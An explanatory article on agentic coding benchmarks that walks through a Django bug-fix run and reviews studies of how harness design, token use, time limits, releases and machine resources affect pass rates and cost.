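# Agentic coding benchmarks: how speed, cost, tool calls and the choice of harness should count alongside task success

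## What happens in a benchmark run and what can be recorded

An agentic coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks, usually bugs to fix or features to add in real software, with an automatic check on the results. It tests coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that builds the model's input, gives it tools, carries out the actions specified in its output and determines when the run ends. Examples of models are GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and examples of harnesses (called "scaffolds" in many papers) are Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as this pairing of model and harness. The same model in a different harness, or with different settings, is a different agent.

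Most leaderboards rank agents by pass rate (pass@1 in papers), the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. Suppose two agents have the same pass rate, but one takes five times as long or costs ten times as much. Or suppose one model beats another in one harness but loses to it when both move to a different one. What should the people running the benchmark report?

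In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), two models each used about 40 times more tokens per solved task in OpenCode than in another harness, Goose, while pass rates stayed within eight percentage points of each other. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and providers bill for it.) *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks, and two models swapped ranks in six of nine comparisons. This result needs some caution because the models chosen were already close in performance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites ten reruns of one model in one harness whose scores spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points even though nothing had been changed.

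### One bug, from report to verdict

Django is a Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse told its developers about a small flaw in how it checks usernames. The check uses the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so "alice" followed by a line break is accepted. The fix is to replace `$` with `\Z`, once in each of two validators. Debian's *validators.py*, a copy of the fixed file, is 25 lines long.

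The bug is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such problems checked by humans. Its label there is `django__django-11099`, and FriendliAI's *Example usage* features it in a demonstration. The bug, the file and the fix are real, but the run described here is invented. It is based on the sample session in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the loop inside Claude Code.

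Before the model does anything, the benchmark software starts a container, an isolated environment holding the Django repository as it was before the bug fix, without the tests that were added with the human fix. The harness then assembles the first request to the model from general instructions, a description of each available tool, and Grosse's report.

The model's first response contains two tool calls, one to read `validators.py` and one to search the existing tests for the validators' names. A tool call is a request for the harness to carry out one action. The model chooses which files to look at, but the harness determines whether to permit the calls, whether to run them together or one after the other, and how much of the output to send back. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run read-only tools at the same time but runs tools that make changes one after the other.

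A turn is one request to the model plus its response. On the second turn, the model has the file contents and asks for two edits, one per validator. On the third, it asks to run Django's authentication tests. It doesn't have to run tests, and some models would stop after the edits. The harness sets how long a command may run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent and had it kill any command after 30 seconds, while *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed the same harness 120 seconds.

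The tests pass, and on the fourth turn the model writes a short closing message with no tool call, which Claude Code treats as the end of the run. GitHub describes a similar process for its Copilot CLI, in which the harness runs whatever tools the model requested and calls the model again, and the model determines when to stop. Other harnesses require an explicit signal. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has to run a command whose output begins with a set completion marker (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*).

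The harness can also end the run itself when the agent exhausts its budget, which is a limit on the time, turns, tokens or money that an attempt may use. *CrossSWE* (2026) allows 300 steps and $10 of model cost per attempt. Such limits also influence how agents behave. The researchers in the code-reuse study found that agents in mini-SWE-agent tended to use the whole budget exploring and then submit nothing, so they changed the harness to show a running count of commands used. OpenCode, the other harness in their study, has no built-in step or cost limit, and its runs had only a 40-minute time limit.

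The verifier runs last. It is the set of tests or checks that decides whether the agent solved the task. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the verifier applies the agent's patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus others (a median of 51 per task) that check existing behaviour. Every test must pass. The agent's own test run on turn three doesn't affect the result. It was also weak evidence of a fix, because the old tests hadn't caught the bug, so passing them showed only that the edit had broken nothing they covered.

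The verifier tests how the code behaves, so different patches can pass. Grosse had proposed changing both ends of the pattern, to `\A` and `\Z`, but the contributor who finished the real patch kept the `^` after confirming that it behaves the same way as `\A` in this setting. A test that feeds in a username with a trailing line break would accept either version. However, a verifier can also crash because of how the run was set up. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, under two harnesses, the agent and the grader used different versions of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 13 trials the agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader then crashed.

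### Turns, tool calls and tokens

The run had four turns and five tool calls. Its token counts depend on the model and the harness, but made-up round numbers are enough to show the general pattern.

| Turn | What the model asks for | Tool calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file; search the tests | 2 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 2 | Edit both validators | 2 | 5,500 | 300 |
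| 3 | Run the authentication tests | 1 | 6,000 | 100 |
| 4 | Nothing (closing message) | 0 | 7,000 | 100 |
| Total | | 5 | 22,500 | 700 |

The input grows because the model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole history each time, with the latest response and tool results added at the end. The text in this run comes to 7,100 tokens if counted once, but the model received 22,500 tokens of input. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that token usage therefore grows quadratically with the number of calls, which is why a long run can cost far more than its length suggests.

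Providers reduce this cost with caching. They charge less for cached tokens, which are input tokens they have already processed and the harness sends again. If caching works perfectly here, 15,500 of the 22,500 input tokens are cached and 7,000 are new. Epoch AI sets separate budgets for the two kinds, with 2 million uncached tokens (including output) and 20 million cached tokens. A single total would combine tokens that have different prices.

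None of the three counts can replace another. With only a command line, as in mini-SWE-agent, the model could read the file and search the tests in one command, fix both validators in a second, run the tests in a third and submit with a fourth. It would then make four tool calls instead of five and produce an identical patch. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, makes the model write more tokens per turn, possibly without adding any turns or calls. *CrossSWE* therefore sets reasoning effort to "high" for every model.

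The definition of a "turn" also varies. Anthropic's documentation counts four turns in a session like this one, but the turn limit in the same software counts only turns with tool calls, so the session could finish under a limit of three. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a standard for logging runs, also records the user's opening message as a step, for a total of five. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* uses "turn" for a whole stage of work, which may include 120 commands.

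Disputes of this kind are easy to settle if someone has kept the trajectory, the full record of an attempt with every model response, action and result. For each step, Harbor's format can record a timestamp, the model's message and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, the input, output and cached tokens, and the cost. With this record, anyone can recount turns by their own definition or see how long the agent waited for tests. A harness's summary totals are less reliable. In Claude Code's results, the `usage` field leaves out subagents, which are helpers the main agent can start, and the cost fields may be zero after a crash. A benchmark that copied these fields without checking them could understate the cost of some runs.

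Published results include less than the logs contain. SWE-bench's main leaderboard gives each entry one result, the percentage of tasks resolved. *CrossSWE* also reports average input tokens, output tokens, steps and cost. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) argues that cost and latency should be reported alongside success because they determine whether anyone can deploy the agent.

### Running time and METR's "time horizon"

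METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes widely quoted "time horizons" for leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent runs. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to those human times and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that point was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

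The calculation does not use the agent's running time. A task that took the experts two hours counts as a two-hour task whether the agent takes six minutes or all night. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, but it declines to give exact running times because they vary so much with the agent setup and the inference provider, the company whose servers run the model.

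Time horizons are misread often enough that METR has published warnings. METR (2026) points out that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over any task of that length, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. METR still measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

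### Why leaderboards list models, and what readers want from them

When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the model's name was a fair label for an entry because every model used the same search program and there was no agent in the present sense. The benchmark took 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects. For each issue, the program used keywords to pick out files that looked relevant, and the model received the issue and those files in one request and replied with a patch. Claude 2 came first, solving 1.96% of the issues. The software around the model still affected the score. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had changed, its score rose to 4.8%.

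The SWE-bench leaderboard soon included harnesses as well as models. The project's own harness, SWE-agent, reached 12.47% in March 2024, and later entries included simple loops, search-based systems and systems that make several attempts and review them. A model's name was therefore no longer enough to identify what had produced a score. The maintainers mainly wanted to evaluate language models, so they added a view in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. This view is now the default for SWE-bench Verified, but its results also need to be read with the harness version in mind. SWE-bench warns that results from mini-SWE-agent 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, because 2.x has models act through formal tool calls, while 1.x extracted commands from their text.

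That default view serves readers who want to know which model is stronger. Someone choosing a product wants to know which combination of model and harness to pay for, and will care about cost and running time. *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained*, from OpenHands, a company that sells a harness, describes an index that shows ability, cost and running time side by side. Other readers want to know what a model can do at its best, for example to judge whether it poses a risk.

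In *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on everyday tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 53.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, 8.2 points below its average across five harnesses. How to use this result depends on the reader's purpose. A firm whose staff already work in Claude Code needs the 53.2% figure, but for someone ranking models, the 8.2-point shortfall is a distortion. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) accordingly treats the fit between a model and a harness as signal when the aim is to select a system to deploy, and as error when the aim is to rank models on their own. An evaluator looking for the model's best performance would look for a harness that suits it better. METR does something similar, trying each new model on a small development set and choosing a harness for it before the scored runs begin.

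## How the harness shapes what a model does

A harness influences a run through the tools it offers, the text it sends to the model, the plans and helpers it supports, and its rules for retrying and stopping. Two complete harnesses usually differ in all of these, so comparing their scores doesn't show which part caused the difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, avoided this problem by adding one part at a time to mini-SWE-agent. They tested the models Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, the agent can run an existing program and must write a new one that behaves the same way. The score is the share of tests that the new program passes, so an unfinished program can still earn points.

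| Part added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Structured file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning lists and skills (instructions that the model can load when it needs them) had smaller benefits, while general-purpose subagents lowered both scores.

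### Tools and edit formats

Armin Ronacher, a software developer, explains that a model writes its tool calls in a format it learned in training. The harness checks the arguments before it runs the tool. If the check fails, the harness returns an error and the model usually tries again, which takes another turn.

Edits fail more easily than most tool calls. In the search-and-replace format, the model must quote the text to be replaced exactly as it appears in the file, then supply the new text. In the Django bug, the faulty pattern appears in both validators, so quoting only the pattern produces two matches, and some harnesses reject the edit. The model then has to quote more of the surrounding code or, if the tool allows it, ask to change every match. OpenAI's Codex instead uses a patch format called `apply_patch`. With only a command line, the model can use any editing method available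 there, but it has to get the command right.

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of a model's tools matters when the tools can do about the same things. They gave three models six different interfaces and ran each combination ten times on 65 software issues. The baseline was a command line alone. Four others each added one thing to it: simple file tools, a search tool that takes plain-language questions, a scratchpad, or a tool for tracking hypotheses. The sixth replaced the command line with Python code. Each model solved a similar share of the issues with all six interfaces.

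Other measures changed more. With the simple file tools, the chance that Qwen3Coder-30B would solve an issue in all nine attempts rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only one to three percentage points. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which were most common with the weakest model. The search tool led all three models to read a wider range of files, including more of the relevant ones, but their final patches changed little. Python cut steps by 41.6% and token use by 56.3%, because a model can put several operations into one block of code. The scratchpad and the hypothesis tracker had little effect, since the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

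Taking tools away can have much larger effects. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harness with a fixed loop and interchangeable parts to test three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the command line was the only tool left, the smallest Nemotron model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. It kept calling tools from its training that the harness no longer had. The largest Nemotron model's score rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost, partly because it could combine several operations in one command.

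With only a command line, the Mistral model's score fell from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified, where a third of its runs ended without an edit, but rose from 37.1% to 43.8% on Terminal-Bench. The fall is statistically significant, but the rise amounts to six tasks and is not. Such changes may have little effect on a strong model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the shell. In both cases, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on 45 hard problems.

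### What the model can still see

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the harness uses some of that space before the agent starts work. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the general instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. File contents, test output and the model's own replies then gradually fill the rest. When the window is full, mini-SWE-agent ends the run. Other harnesses shorten old tool results or replace old history with a summary so the agent can continue, but this may remove information the model needs later.

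*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness. The basic version sent the whole conversation every time and stopped when it no longer fitted in the context window. The modified version began shortening tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest results whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end, with tighter limits the older they were. In one run on a Django bug, it reduced a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness kept the full text but no longer sent it to the model.

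The modified version also detected stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit, and prompted the model to try something else. A few other safeguards prevented predictable mistakes with commands. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified stayed the same.

| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, basic version | Tasks solved, modified version |
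|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, the modified version also raised the average share of target tests that a patch fixed from 28% to 49%. The basic version often ran out of room, while the modified version could keep working and took about twice as many turns. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, so almost none could benefit from the change. The pattern was the same on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks that require a lot of reading, where the modified version solved 72 tasks to the basic version's 31 in a small window, and 99 to 101 in the largest.

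Lewis tested the changes together, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from shortening and how much from handling stalled work. Lewis also ran each version only once on each task. The gain would probably be smaller against Claude Code or OpenCode, which compact the history automatically, than against the harness used for comparison, which stops when the window is full. Three other models also solved more tasks with the modified version in the smallest window.

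Fan and colleagues found a similar relationship with window size. Averaged over their four models, managing the context raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points in a 32,000-token window but by only 2.7 points in a 128,000-token window. They also tried storing the removed text and giving the model a tool to retrieve it. In more than half of the settings with this tool, the model never used it, and success was no higher than when the harness discarded the text.

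Compressing earlier context can hurt performance when the model still needs it. On ProgramBench, compression cut prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but both models' scores fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models lost requirements and debugging details. But the runs also became much shorter, so the agents may instead have stopped too soon.

### Plans and subagents

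A planning aid is usually a to-do list that the model writes and updates, and that the harness includes in later requests. In tests by Fan and colleagues, it mostly helped the weakest model, the smallest Nemotron, to get as far as making an edit. Planning reduced the share of that model's SWE-bench Verified runs that ended without an edit from 68.6% to 27.8%, and its success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the largest Nemotron model and the Mistral model, planning cut costs by about 30%, mainly by removing repeated checks after an edit. Their success rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

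Asking a model for an upfront plan or status updates can also make it stop before it has finished the work. OpenAI's guide for developers who build harnesses around its Codex models recommends removing such prompts for this reason.

A subagent starts with an empty history and a request from the main agent, works with a limited set of tools and sends back a report. This keeps its searches and failed attempts out of the main agent's context, but the main agent sees only what the report includes. On ProgramBench, the helpful subagents had narrow jobs: studying the original program's behaviour, comparing the new program's output with it and reviewing the submission. The unhelpful ones had general roles such as "architecture design" and "code generation". Hu and colleagues think these roles may have added coordination work or produced material that didn't fit the task.

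The narrow subagents appear to have helped by correcting how much the agent tested the original program. In mini-SWE-agent, some runs used up their budget on unfocused probing, and others began writing code after only a few checks. On a task based on `jq`, a tool for processing data, the agent made 133 probes and its program passed 25% of the tests. With all the added parts, it made 43 probes and passed 68%. On a calendar program, probes increased from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%. These subagents suit ProgramBench's central problem of closely copying a program's behaviour, so they may not bring the same gain on ordinary bug fixes.

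### Retrying and stopping

A harness also needs rules for responses that break off and for models that repeat themselves. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, responses from Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue in 52 attempts. OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response. All but one of those attempts failed.

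OpenCode's pass rate with Qwen3.8-27B was eight to nine points below that of the other two harnesses. When the researchers raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase is consistent with the limit having lowered the pass rate, but it falls just short of statistical significance. A leaderboard would have shown only the model's weaker score, not that a missing "continue" was probably part of the reason.

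The harness that Fan and colleagues built sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Ending hopeless runs saves money, but the rule could also stop an agent that is waiting for a slow server to start. They used the same rule in every test, so its separate effect is unknown. Failures seem to depend partly on the harness. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, each harness had a characteristic pattern of failures that recurred with both models.

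### When a richer harness helps

OpenCode has most of the parts described above, while mini-SWE-agent has almost none. Hu and colleagues compared these two harnesses before testing the parts separately, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 70 from ProgramBench and all 54 from GitTaskBench, in which the agent must work out how to use an existing code repository to reach a goal.

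On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of issue repairs, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The trend was less steady with the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the models in the middle more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

This is likely because repair follows a fairly fixed routine of finding the fault, changing a few functions and running the tests. A strong model can do this from a command line, while a weaker one benefits from tools and prompts that guide it through the steps. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained recent models on repair tasks, which would also reduce the models' need for help.

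On ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, mainly the stronger models gained from OpenCode. These tasks have no standard routine, and a ProgramBench solution can run to tens of thousands of lines. A richer harness gives the model more options, but the model has to judge which tools to use and when to delegate. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.80 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding the five kinds of parts to mini-SWE-agent made up most of that difference.

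The narrowing on repair tasks is less certain than it appears. A lead of 2.67 points is eight tasks out of 300, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that even 445 tasks are too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about five points. All ten models also ran with their reasoning mode off. In a small test in the same paper, switching that mode off lowered another Qwen model's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not lower it in OpenCode or Claude Code. OpenCode's advantage might therefore have been smaller with reasoning on.

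### One harness, 35 releases

The parts of a harness also change from one release to the next. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode and 10 for Qwen Code. The study tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code CLI, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, with the same locally hosted model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

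The share of tasks solved ranged from 23.0% to 39.0% across releases and averaged 30.5%. It showed no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231), and one of the earliest releases, v0.0.14, scored highest. Token use rose significantly, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of over 70%. The initial prompt grew by about 8% and runs took 18% more turns. These increases compound because the harness resends the history on every turn.

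Individual updates could make a large difference. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks (26.0%) with 52% more tokens. It included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. The later update from 0.2.3 to 0.3.0 more than doubled token use, but the share of tasks solved rose from 26.0% to 33.0%. Both updates passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the software works but not how well the agent performs or how many tokens it uses.

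Some of the variation in success is probably chance. The two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks, so about six of the 50 changed outcome with no change to the software. The best and worst releases were only eight tasks apart. Fifty tasks are also too few to rule out a modest improvement in success over time, though the increase in tokens is much clearer.

Identifying the software behind a result therefore requires the harness's version as well as its name, especially when the result includes cost. But older versions are not always worse. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also tested a year-old release of Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 again came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard problems.

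### Models trained inside a harness

A company that develops a model can also build a harness for it, called a native harness, and train the model inside it. The model may adapt to that harness's edit format or way of arranging the history. It could then do worse in another harness for reasons that have little to do with programming ability.

Some developers say they train this way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) inside the same harness that customers use. OpenAI tells developers that adopting its `apply_patch` tool is a major way to improve performance, and Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that the company has talked about training its models to use it. The case for Claude is more speculative. Willison describes Ronacher's theory that Anthropic trained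 its recent models on Claude Code's edit tools, which would explain why they make more mistakes with the custom edit tools in other harnesses, such as Pi.

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare them before and after training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran several open models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. The two trained models in this table learned from runs recorded in OpenHands, and their OpenHands scores come from their developers.

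| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, after training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, after training | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego scores 8.4% in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of most of its tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training in one harness causes the wide spread in scores across harnesses, because scores varied less before that training.

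The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. The original Qwen3-32B also loses more than two-thirds of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, so some of the spread existed before training. Training also improved the models in every harness, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands. Much of that improvement carried over to Claude Code, where it gained 19.2 points, but much less carried over to OpenCode (8.2) and mini-SWE-agent (6.4).

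The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that models can come to depend on the order in which a harness presents history, or on its cues for when to reflect and stop, and describes training in varied harnesses to prevent this. That may not fully solve the problem. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compared a model from the KAT-Coder-V2.5 family with its base model and found that the gains still depended on the harness, though the researchers couldn't isolate the cause.

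Another approach is to develop the model and harness together. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed the tools during training as the model improved. Removing those tools afterwards lowered the model's score by up to 7.7 points.

Some skill does transfer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained models to repair code without an agent loop, and they also became better at solving issues as agents. Large commercial models also show little sign of needing their native harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in the other three harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of those tasks in three runs of Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about two points, which was not statistically significant after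 correction for multiple comparisons. If training inside Claude Code helps Claude there, the effect on its pass rate is small.

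## Measuring elapsed time

Changing the harness can make an agent much slower while leaving its pass rate almost unchanged. Wall-clock time, measured from the start of an attempt to its end, shows this difference. But it also includes delays unrelated to the model or the harness, so two published times may not be comparable.

Elapsed time has six parts. A request may wait in a queue until the provider has a free server. The server then reads the input and generates the response token by token. Tools take time to run, and the harness takes time to start up, check permissions and pass results back. In everyday use, the agent may also wait for a person to approve a command or answer a question. Benchmarks usually remove this wait by letting the agent act without approval.

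Someone measuring from outside can't easily separate queueing from reading. Most measurements therefore combine them, together with network delay, as the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the start of the response. This gives a simple formula:

*Elapsed time = (turns × time to first token) + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second) + tool time + harness overhead + waiting for a person − overlap*

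Overlap is the time saved by running tasks at the same time. If an agent runs two four-minute test suites in parallel, the machine does eight minutes of work but only four minutes pass. A single agent has limited opportunity to do this. According to *SPORK* (2026), only 15–25% of tool calls in SWE-bench and GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, could run in parallel with the call before them.

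In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), OpenAI estimated how long its agents take with much the same sum, but counted reading time and network delay separately and had no term for queueing. Reading the input is usually quick if caching works. When Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with two open models on their own server for *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), reading took 1.4–9.0% of the model's time and generating the output took the rest.

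### The same run on two servers

As an example with made-up figures, suppose an agent takes 40 turns to fix a bug. On each turn, it waits 1.5 seconds for the first token and writes 600 tokens. It also makes 38 tool calls that take one second each and runs the project's tests twice, at 240 seconds per run. These steps happen one after another, nobody has to approve anything, and the harness's own overhead is negligible.

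| Part of the run | Seconds at 60 tokens a second | Seconds at 120 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for 40 first tokens | 60 | 60 |
| Generating 24,000 tokens | 400 | 200 |
| 38 short tool calls | 38 | 38 |
| Two test runs | 480 | 480 |
| Total | 978 | 778 |

Doubling the token speed shortens the run by only 20%, because the tests take up about half of the run time. Even if the model wrote its text instantly, the run would last 578 seconds.

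If the benchmark stops every attempt after 900 seconds, the agent fails on the slower server and passes on the faster one, even though without the limit it would write the same tokens, run the same commands and produce the same patch on both. Pass rates under a time limit therefore depend partly on speed, even if the leaderboard doesn't report speed.

### Where the time goes in practice

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finished within a second, and together they took less than 1% of the tool time.

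Waiting for the user's next message took up 92.3% of the total time in these sessions. Once a user had sent a request, tools took about 60% of the time until the agent finished, and the model took about 40%. The median request took 38 seconds, but a few very long ones raised the average to 4.3 minutes.

Some of the tool time passed while no tool was running. Codex logs how long most commands ran and how long their results took to come back. The difference was 18.6% of the total, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that much of it was spent waiting for approval.

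The speeds in the invented run are realistic, but real speeds don't stay constant. With about 12,000 tokens of input, Codex produced a median of 74 tokens a second and took about 1.5 seconds to start. Near 185,000 tokens, it produced 55 a second and took 2.9 seconds to start. A harness that keeps the history short may therefore also get responses faster.

On benchmarks, tools tend to take a smaller share of the time than in these sessions. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports 35% for SWE-bench Verified and 40% for Terminal-Bench 2.0, while *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports an average of 39% across three coding benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues found at most 18% on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. These shares depend on the server's speed as well as on the tools. In the invented run, the tools' share rises from 53% to 67% only because tokens arrive faster.

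Elapsed time also depends on when the clock starts. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of 144 tasks, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Including this start-up would make reported times 45–92% longer than leaving it out.

After start-up, tests are often the slowest thing an agent runs. They took 73.3% of command-line time with one model in that study and 44.5% with the other. Some of this time is avoidable, and the waste shows up in running times but not in pass rates. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that, on its longest projects, agents would start a full test suite lasting well over 20 minutes when a handful of tests would have covered the change.

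### Time limits and machine limits

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the maintainers took the score down because time limits affect how difficult a task is. OpenBlock Labs reran the agent with the correct limits, and it still came first.

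Slow models can also be excluded before a comparison starts. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested 36 open models on SWE-bench Verified and counted any attempt longer than two hours as a failure. They left out several strong model families, including DeepSeek, because trial runs had taken too long for their experimental budget. Readers who see only the results might not realise that speed helped determine which models were included.

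The same study simulated a system that tries a small model first and hands the task to a larger one if the small model fails or runs out of time. The system solved as many tasks as the larger model alone and used 16.4% less GPU time. This worked because the small model tended to finish early on the tasks it could solve. If a time limit isn't too tight, many of the attempts it cuts off would probably have failed anyway.

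Terminal-Bench has since moved to much longer time limits, with version 4.0 allowing eight hours for every task. Frontier models rarely or never run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit this long mostly prevents server speed from affecting the pass rate, but a success after seven hours counts the same as one after ten minutes unless the leaderboard reports time separately.

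Limits on memory and processors can change scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container the recommended resources and killed it if it exceeded them even briefly. The loosest had no cap, and its pass rate was 6 percentage points higher.

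The pass rate rose mostly after resources passed three times the recommended amount. Tripling the recommended resources cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the pass rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let agents succeed with memory-intensive approaches. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, and under tight limits the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch instead.

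The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench (2026) later reported that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had resource limits that were too low for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

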